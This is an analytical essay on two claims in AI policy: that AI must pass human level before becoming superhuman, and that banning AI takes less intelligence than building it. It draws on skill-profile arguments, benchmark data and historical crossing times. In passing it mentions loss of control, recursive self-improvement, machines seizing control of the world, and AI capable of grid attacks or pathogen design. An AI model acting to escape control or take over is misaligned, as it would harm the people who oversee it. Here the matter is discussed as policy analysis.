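# Must superhuman AI be human-level first, and does banning AI take less intelligence than building it?

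## What do the two claims say, and how are they connected?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers, legislators and campaigners want governments to ban or pause the development of such systems because they expect people to lose control of them. Two claims affect what people expect of a ban.

One claim is that an AI must be human-level before it is superhuman. If that is right, there will be a period in which AI is capable enough to alarm people and to help them, but not yet capable enough to overpower them. An everyday analogy is a girl who grows taller than her mother. At some point the two are exactly the same height, and everyone in the house sees it coming.

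The other claim is that banning AI takes less intelligence than building it, just as a town council can close a bridge that none of its members could have designed. On this view, people could impose a ban in time, perhaps with help from AI of limited capability.

The height analogy treats intelligence as a single quantity, which it may not be. The bridge analogy assumes that there is only one project to stop, that whoever bans it controls it, and that nobody is building another elsewhere. The two claims are independent, so a person can accept either one and reject the other.

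### What the words mean

Human-level AI is AI that matches a capable human at every cognitive task and at similar cost. The definition includes cost because a machine that reproduces human thinking at any price could plausibly arrive years before one that does so for the price of a human worker, though people often imagine the two arriving together (Katja Grace, 2015, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*). Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

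The phrase "every cognitive task" causes further problems. If an AI's skills improve at different rates, many of them will be far beyond human level by the time the weakest reaches it, so "human-level" is really a minimum. The definition is also strict enough to miss things that people care about. AI Impacts (2014) imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but very cheap haircuts. On a strict test that AI is not human-level, even though it puts the hairdressers out of work. A looser test would require only that buyers prefer what the machine produces, but many ordinary machines already pass it.

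Superhuman AI exceeds the best humans. It is narrowly superhuman if it does so in one skill, as chess programs do, and a superintelligence if it does so in nearly all skills. Other authors define these terms differently. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) reserves "superhuman" for AI systems that together reach human level at virtually all tasks and go well past it at some. Under that definition, superhuman AI must be human-level. The definition doesn't settle whether any time would pass between AI reaching human level and becoming superhuman, and without that time there would be no period of warning.

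Definitions of "superintelligence" vary just as much. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 30,000 others, concerns AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, according to Mindplex's critical piece *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*. The table of definitions in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets a higher bar, requiring the system to outperform the collective expertise of humanity. An AI could meet the first definition and fall well short of the second, so when a rule began to apply would depend on which definition it used.

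A ban is a binding prohibition, temporary or permanent, on developing AI beyond a stated limit. A pause is a ban meant to end, either after a set time or when stated conditions hold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would both prohibit superintelligent systems outright and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, Common Dreams reports. A pause can turn out to be permanent. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists halting some category of work until people are confident that it is safe as one way to slow AI, and she notes that for an intrinsically unsafe system such a halt would never end.

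### Less intelligence than what?

The claim that a ban takes less intelligence runs together three comparisons:

- (a) people banning AI, against people building it;
- (b) people banning AI, against people building it safely;
- (c) an AI able to bring about or enforce a ban, against an AI able to build its own successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for an international ban, have comparison (a) in mind. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they guess that if publishing new algorithms were a crime, about 999 in 1,000 people and almost every company would stop, and they leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the same site, they add that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology and have used it, for instance on chemical weapons. On this view, a ban is familiar work for legislators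 and police, while building smarter-than-human AI still takes an unknown number of scientific breakthroughs (one, or five, as they put it).

How hard a ban is to achieve depends heavily on what the people under it want. Grace's extreme example is that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without any treaty or inspectorate, because eating sand is in almost nobody's interest and almost everybody knows it. She argues that if AI is bad enough for whoever builds it, a ban could largely be a matter of spreading good information, plus some way of dealing with irrational people and people with unusual values. If many people expect to gain from building AI, the ban has to work against their efforts, and how hard that is depends partly on their ingenuity.

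A ban also requires more than intelligence. People who may distrust each other have to agree to it, and Grace lists among the standard objections that some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. So someone can consistently believe that a ban takes little intelligence and that nobody will manage one. A single company, by contrast, can build AI without the consent of the others.

Grace herself makes comparison (b). She complains that people worried about AI were willing to attempt a perfectly good "god-machine" but regarded coordinating large numbers of people as delusional. She concludes only that it is far from obvious that slowing AI down is much harder than designing an acceptably safe version of a machine that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else designs a dangerous one.

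An argument can easily switch between the claim that banning AI takes less intelligence than building it and the claim that banning it takes less than building it safely. The first claim implies the second, because building AI safely includes building it and so takes at least as much intelligence. The reverse doesn't hold, because a ban could be harder than building AI but easier than building it safely. In that case, a ban would be a better bet than trying to build AI safely, but a careless builder might still finish before either succeeded.

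Comparison (c) is about machines rather than people, and specifically about which ability AI acquires first. An AI able to build its own successor could start recursive self-improvement, in which each AI does the research that produces a more capable one. An AI useful for a ban might help governments reach an agreement, check that the parties keep to it, or, in the extreme case, impose the ban by force. Grace opens her essay with the extreme case, an old proposal to build machines that seize control of the world early, without destroying it, to forestall a ruinous machine. Such a machine would not be an AI of limited capability. The comparison for people also doesn't settle the comparison for machines, because people might find diplomacy easier than machine-learning research while AI systems get good at the research first.

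### From the two claims to a ban in time

Together, the claims support an argument that people can ban AI before it becomes dangerous. The argument assumes that AI will go through a limited stage, in which it can alarm people and help them but cannot overpower them or build its successors without them.

1. Before AI becomes dangerous, it passes through a limited stage. (The claim that human level comes first supports this premise.)
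2. The limited stage lasts long enough for people to act. (People often rest this premise on the same claim, which gives it much weaker support.)
3. A ban needs no more than people, together with AI from the limited stage, can supply. (The claim that a ban takes less intelligence supports this premise.)
4. Therefore a ban can come before dangerous AI.

The premises don't quite match the claims in several places. Premise 1 is about AI being limited before it is dangerous, while the claim behind it is about AI being human-level before it is superhuman. These are equivalent only if AI becomes dangerous somewhere above human level, and it might become dangerous earlier, through one strong skill. AI research is an obvious candidate for the skill that matters most. AI Impacts cautions that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies.

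Premise 2 is a claim about duration, and you can't infer a duration from the order of events. A girl passes her mother's height whether she grows quickly or slowly. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asks how long AI will take to get from the level of an ordinary human to Einstein's. Someone can accept the order and still expect that time to be very short. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) includes a limited stage, but perhaps a very short one. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and the best experts in every other field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027.

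The length of the stage also depends partly on what people do during it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that plans must allow for superintelligence in 2027, but notes that collective action by companies or governments would push the dates back. A partial slowdown could therefore give people the time they need to put a full ban in place.

Premise 3 relies on comparison (a) for whatever people do by themselves and on comparison (c) for whatever they need from AI. The argument doesn't use comparison (b), with safe building, which bears on the separate choice of whether to put effort into a ban or into making AI safe. The conclusion is only that a ban *can* come first, not that governments would choose one.

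A ban that people impose now, without help from AI, doesn't depend on AI having a limited stage still to come, let alone a long one. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes something close to this. He wants to stop the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to act before 2027. Proposals like these don't depend on the claim that human level comes first, and if that claim were false, the case for hurrying would be stronger. They also don't require a ban to take less intelligence than building AI, only that people today can achieve one before the builders finish.

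### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI is superhuman in some skills, unreliable in others, and already doing part of its own research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that an unreleased Claude raised a bound related to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that two mathematicians examined the result. An Anthropic mathematician also announced a proof of the hypothesis itself, found with Claude; Common Dreams described it as unverified, while Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, counts it as proved. Models do worse where no automatic check exists. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research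 acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Success varied by kind of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that runs and serves finished models. At Anthropic, METR found benchmark scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can't properly check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads company data on everyday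 research as showing far less ability than the benchmarks do. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

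## Is there one human level that an AI must reach?

By late 2026 AI was producing new results in number theory, but METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them. It's hard to say whether AI with such uneven abilities is above or below human level. People often picture intelligence as a ladder, with insects near the bottom and humans a long way up, so that AI must reach the human rung before it can climb higher.

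The alternative is to describe an AI by its capability profile, meaning its level in each skill. If those skills improve at different rates, an AI can be far above people in some and far below them in others, and it may never be at human level in all of them at once.

### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued against ranking intelligence on a single scale in a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel. He imagines trying to rank parrots, octopuses, squirrels, blue whales and other animals by intelligence, and points out that nobody has evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which people can't do, but it is much less intelligent than people in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

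An AI that is at least as good as every person at every skill, and better at some, would clearly be smarter than humans, even without a single scale of intelligence. The lack of a scale makes the comparison unclear only when an AI is better at some skills and worse at others, which has been true of all AI so far.

Kelly also predicts that no single machine will ever do everything better than people, because engineers always face trade-offs. This is a weaker argument. Trade-offs limit what you can get from fixed resources, and the human brain had few. AI Impacts notes that it evolved under tight limits on energy and head size, which don't apply to machines. A data centre could make all the trade-offs Kelly has in mind and still beat people at everything. A collection of specialised systems that together did so would also have much the same effect as a single machine.

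The best evidence for the ladder comes from correlations between test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for the same pattern in language models, treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% for people.

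Some of that 90% probably reflects only the passage of time, because later models are better than early ones at everything. The shared factor also seems to be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released since September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The 64% comes from only four models, so Krakauer treats it as provisional.

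Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that there is one human level, though. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly across children of different ages because both grow with age, but a child doesn't necessarily reach adult height and an adult vocabulary in the same year. Krakauer's method compares models with each other and rescales their scores in a way that removes how far each one is from human level. AI skills could all rise together and still pass human level at very different times.

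### What gradual improvement proves

If an AI's chess improves gradually from worse than yours to better than yours, at some point it plays exactly as well as you. The same is true of any skill that improves gradually from below your level to above it.

The argument doesn't extend to two skills at once. An AI that starts out worse than a human at both chess and diplomacy and ends up better at both has to pass the human's level in each, but it doesn't have to do so at the same time. For example, it could already be better at chess when it reaches the human's level at diplomacy. With more skills, there are more ways to avoid matching the human at all of them at once.

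Combining all the skills into one score restores the guarantee that a gradually improving AI must reach the human level before passing it. But an AI with the human score could be very good at half the skills and very bad at the rest, so it need not resemble a person. The date when AI reaches that score would also depend on how the score is calculated.

Even in a single skill, AI doesn't always pass through human level before exceeding it. The first search engines were already far better than any person at recalling the contents of large numbers of web pages. In other skills, AI can't surpass people at all. AI Impacts observes, for example, that people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

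It also isn't obvious which human the AI has to match. AI Impacts points out that no one person can do every task as well as the person who does it best, so only the human population as a whole is "human-level" in that sense. An AI that matched the best specialist in each field would be more capable than any individual who has ever lived.

Matching a capable human at every skill is a lower standard, but Grace argues that an AI that met it would still be what people usually think of as extremely superhuman, because the standard sets only a minimum for each skill. Her example is that any AI built to match people in 2015 would have been much better than them at arithmetic.

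### How skills combine

Suppose a capable human scores 100 in each of three skills, and an AI scores 140, 120 and 60. Whether the AI is better overall depends on how the skills combine.

| How the skills combine | AI's overall level (human = 100) | Where this applies |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 107 | Three separate contests, with the points added up |
| Geometric mean | 100 | Each skill multiplies the effect of the others |
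| Harmonic mean | 93 | Three stages of work, one after another |
| Weakest link | 60 | An assembly line with all three stages running at once |

The harmonic mean here is 3 ÷ (1/140 + 1/120 + 1/60), or about 93. It suits work done in stages because it reflects the total time taken. If the scores are speeds and a project has three stages that each take the human an hour, the AI needs about 43 minutes for the first stage, 50 for the second and 100 for the third. Its total is 193 minutes, against 180 for the human. Being faster at the first two stages could make up for the slow third, but even if the AI did them instantly, it would still need 100 minutes to finish.

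On a three-stage assembly line, the slowest stage sets the rate at which finished items come out, so speeding up the other two doesn't increase output at all.

If the human does the third stage of the project and the AI does the rest, they finish in about 153 minutes, faster than either could alone. As long as an AI is slower than people at some stage of the work, its owners have a reason to keep people involved.

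The choice between these measures greatly affects when AI reaches "human level". If all three skills improve by 10% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the AI's average passed the human's about eight months ago, and its harmonic mean will do so in about nine months. Its weakest skill will take more than five years to reach 100, and by then the other two will be at roughly 233 and 200. People using different measures could therefore differ by six years about when this AI became human-level, even if they agreed on every fact about it.

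None of the measures is correct for every task, because strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another in some tasks but not in others. The first chess engines to beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents did. They won because they could search through vastly more moves, and in chess a deep enough search makes up for much of the weakness in judgement. When no other skill can compensate, the weakest skill limits performance. For example, a diplomat who forgot every evening what the other side had agreed to couldn't do the job, however persuasive he was.

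Substitution can also fail when someone looks for the weakness. Go programs that could beat any professional have lost to amateurs who slowly surrounded a large group of the programs' stones, a threat that a much weaker human player would notice. The programs' other strengths had hidden this weakness in ordinary games.

### Measuring the profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure AI against the full range of human abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains worth ten points each, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard psychological theory of human abilities. It tests each domain with tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give people. An AI that scored 100% would count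 as AGI.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
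| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5's 57% is the sum of ten domain scores, including full marks in two domains and zero in another, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is a bit more than halfway to human level. Each domain is also capped at ten points, so the total can't show how far an AI exceeds an educated adult in, say, mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. An AI that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar framework from Google DeepMind, also with ten faculties, that would produce a "cognitive profile" from tasks the AI hasn't seen before.

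Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores under different assumptions about how far strengths make up for weaknesses. By his figures, GPT-5 had an average of 58, a geometric mean of 16 and a harmonic mean of 0. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16 depends partly on which number he picks. His broader point still holds, that a severe weakness matters much more when strengths can't fully make up for it. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 out of 100 would add only 3 points to its average, but by his formula it would lift the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

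Which of these numbers best describes GPT-5 depends on how well workarounds make up for its missing memory. For example, users paste an entire codebase into a model's working memory because it can't learn the codebase permanently, or connect it to a search engine because it misremembers facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They consider them brittle and expensive, and expect them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

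In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. For more recent models, the evidence comes from tests of narrower abilities.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring, and then win, preferably in few moves. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives September 2026 results for OpenAI's flagship model in two set-ups. Astra's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

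The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so Astra can build on its earlier work.

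The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none, but only 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its main weakness in the Standard harness was apparently in retaining its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI's engineers had already built something to preserve that reasoning.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people then compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain. The Standard figure is better for ranking models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter figure of 99.9% is a better guide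 to what Astra can do for people who want the most from it.

ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it was much more expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the benchmark. Astra is therefore superhuman here in how few actions it uses, but not human-level if that requires a similar cost. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and aren't open-ended like the real world.

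### Strong engineering and weak judgement

An AI's weakest skill seems to limit it most in open-ended work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain kind of model have drifted away from what it can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credit for experiments and full access to the internet. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

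The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, such as patching one software bug, extending the deadline and asking for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

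Even so, the authors firmly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that none could, which its reviewer called "proof by example". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

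The agents also had access to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The model seems to have been better at criticising research than at acting on the criticism, but with only two papers, both bad, we can't tell whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

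Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one model. But both models are older than Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

It's unclear how much this weakness holds AI back from improving AI. When a number measures success, an agent can try thousands of variations and keep whatever works, much as a chess engine searches instead of judging. Agents have beaten human experts at some such tasks, including finding faster ways to train a small language model. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at the leading companies can be measured this way, and how much depends on choosing the right question.

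### Where the first claim is true and where it is false

An AI must reach human level at a skill before becoming superhuman at it if the skill starts below human level and improves gradually. An AI must also be human-level before it is superintelligent, but this is rather trivial, because it can't exceed the best humans at nearly everything without at least matching capable humans at nearly everything. It might start doing both at about the same time.

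The claim is false if it means that an AI must at some stage be roughly equal to a person, or that it must reach human level in every skill before it can be dangerously superhuman. A dangerous act requires only certain skills. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can create a pandemic pathogen, one that can mount a cyber campaign against a power grid, and one that can do all AI research without people. If attacking a power grid took only the first two skills in the example above, the AI with scores of 140, 120 and 60 would already be superhuman at it, though a test of its weakest skill would still rate it at 60.

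A weak skill that limits an AI's overall ability gives people some protection, but that protection could end abruptly. Suppose an AI's overall level equals that of its weakest skill, which is at 60, and its next weakest skill is at 120. If an engineer supplies a tool that raises the weakest skill to 130, the overall level jumps from 60 to 120 without ever being near 100. Astra's two scores suggest that changing the harness can have a similar effect, at least on one benchmark.

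The argument that a ban would come in time depends on AI going through a limited stage before it becomes dangerous. Since intelligence is a profile of separate skills, that stage exists only if AI happens to acquire the alarming and helpful skills before the dangerous ones. If intelligence were a single scale, the order of its levels might guarantee the stage.

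## How long do AI systems take to cross the human range?

Even if AI goes through a limited stage before it becomes dangerous, the stage may be too short to use. Its length depends partly on how long AI takes to cross the human range, the span in a given skill between a weak human performer and the best one. In the games and image tests with the best records, AI took between 3 and 49 years to cross it, though some writers have argued that AI will cross it almost at once because human brains are so alike.

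### Why people expected a quick crossing

The best-known picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It shows intelligence as a line with a mouse and a chimp on the left, then the village idiot, Einstein just to his right, and a long stretch for minds greater than any human's. People tend to think of the two men as opposite ends of the scale, but Yudkowsky puts them close together because their brains have the same parts, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while a chimp's brain differs far more from either. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be way off to the right.

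Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about how much room there is above human intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) predicted that AI would probably pass human level quickly, like a train rushing through "Humanville Station" without stopping. In a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he imagines AI taking many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimp, and more again to reach the village idiot, then passing the leading physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

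The argument has three steps:

1. The least and most intelligent people have brains of nearly the same design.
2. So a machine as intelligent as the first needs little more design work to become as intelligent as the second.
3. So AI will go from one level to the other quickly.

The room above human intelligence doesn't support steps 2 or 3. *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that machines aren't bound by the biological limits on human brains, which include slow neurons as well as head size. That is a good reason to expect AI to surpass people eventually, but not to expect it to progress quickly from weak to strong human performance. The Moon is extremely close compared with the nearest star, but engineers still needed twelve years to get from the first satellite to the first crewed landing on the Moon.

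### Grace's reply

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, accepts step 1 but rejects step 2, arguing that the smartest people might just have better-working copies of the same brain design as everyone else.

Grace imagines a yard full of similar-looking rocket cars, some of which can do hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move. You are building your own car, which is still slower than all of them. A slow car in the yard may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. It already has nearly all the design of a fast car, so an afternoon of tinkering could fix it. Your car has no such design, and Grace suggests that making it as fast could take two centuries. The fact that similar cars in the yard have very different speeds is therefore not a good reason to expect yours to become fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

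Similar brains can differ in performance even more than the cars do. A dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, but when AI passed the level of dead humans years ago, that didn't mean it was about to pass living ones. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains that look alike can differ in whatever makes them intelligent.

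Grace also argues that variation in human intelligence is weak evidence about how hard it is to design an intelligent brain. New harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection keeps removing them. If many of these mutations affect intelligence, the balance between the two processes produces a spread of ability, whether improving a brain by design is easy or nearly impossible. She allows that the spread would be informative if the harm done by a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human.

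Grace's reply removes a reason to expect a quick crossing without giving a reason to expect a slow one. It also assumes that the best AI isn't itself a powerful design held back by a fault, like a rocket car with a broken fuel tank. When the same reader suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of a single design, Grace answered that this would be strange, because people in the field were working so hard that they would already have made the easy repairs. But GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness looks rather like an easy repair that nobody had made yet.

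It's hard to say whether the human range is wide, partly because the size of a gap depends on whether you compare ratios or differences. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander considers the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mouse and chimp is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the gap between chimp and human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Measuring the human range by the years AI takes to cross it avoids this problem, and that time is what matters for a ban.

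### Six historical crossings

AI Impacts has estimated when AI entered and left the human range in several skills. These crossings all ended by 2018, so they don't measure how fast AI is improving now.

| Skill | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: a program's rating passes the best human's | 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | 38 |
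| Go | Before 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: programs beat new players | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | 20 |
| Spotting diabetic eye disease | 1996: a program is just below specialists | 2016: a program matches specialists | 20 |
| Sorting images | 2012: a program beats a typical untrained person | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 |

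How long AI takes to cross the human range depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who appears to give no source for it. The end date, 2006, is better documented. That year the program Rybka had a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human. AI Impacts doesn't use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. Ending in 1997 would cut the crossing from 49 years to 40.

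In draughts, the program Chinook never beat the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew from a match after six draws because of cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls its data somewhat unreliable.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses about the strength of early Go programs. Her end date is the year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games aren't conclusive either, but later that year a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. Grace reasons that if the older version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one would have won more than half.

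The StarCraft crossing is incomplete. Korzekwa (2020) dates its end to when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship series. The next year AlphaStar placed in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so about 135 people could still have been at its level or above. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers this complaint mostly correct.

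The crossing time for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, covers only the top of the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) gives it as about ten years, but the paper's dates are twenty years apart. A 1996 program caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while the average specialist caught 82% and cleared 95%. AI took two decades to roughly catch up at clearing healthy eyes, while keeping its advantage at catching the disease.

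The three-year figure for images comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020). It is the shortest figure and rests on the least human data. The task is to name what is in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. To set the bottom of the range, the researchers and a few friends tried it. The five of them scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The top of the range, about 95%, is the score of the better of two people who had trained for the task. In 2010 the best program scored 72%, just below the worst of the five untrained people, so counting from 2010 would lengthen the crossing to five years. Someone with more talent for sorting photographs might have stayed ahead of the programs for longer, but hardly anyone practises it.

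### Are these skills typical?

Most of the well-documented crossings are in board games, as AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* acknowledges. In backgammon, the crossing took about two decades. Games have ratings and tournaments, so there is plenty of data on how well people play them. Outside games, the data are often missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to measure crossing times in other skills, but the project changed, partly because people had tested some programs only against experts.

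The choice of skills could bias the results in either direction. Some skills, like arithmetic, are missing because machines surpassed people so quickly that nobody held contests, and leaving them out makes the average crossing look slower than it is. Others are missing because AI hadn't finished crossing the human range, which makes the average look faster. In 2017, for example, Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

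Chess might also have an unusually wide human range because brains didn't evolve to play it. Alexander compares a weak player to a child whose powerful gaming computer is locked so that it runs only *Minecraft*. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks in the game, and it is very slow. If a grandmaster has found a way to use more of the underlying computer, a huge difference in chess skill needn't reflect a huge difference in brains. But AI also spent years within the human range at driving, which relies on recognising objects and moving around them, abilities that brains did evolve to have.

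Training complicates the comparison too, because a beginner and a champion differ in practice as well as ability. A reader of Grace's essay on the slow traversal of human level pointed out that the best chess players might be only slightly more intelligent than other people but much better trained. In that case, programs took 49 years to make up for both differences, and crossing the human range of general intelligence could take less time.

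### The crossings of 2025 and 2026

Recent scores have risen much faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about 14 months later, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

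The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch corrected it in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. Some of the early failures may have been due to these errors. But even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so most of the rise is probably due to AI systems getting better at mathematics.

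Neither percentage corresponds to a human level, though. Most people would score zero, and a professional mathematician would probably struggle with problems outside their own field. When AI scored 5%, it may already have been better than nearly every individual, in which case it had crossed most of the human range before the 14 months began. We can only say that AI went from failing almost all of these problems to solving them in a little over a year.

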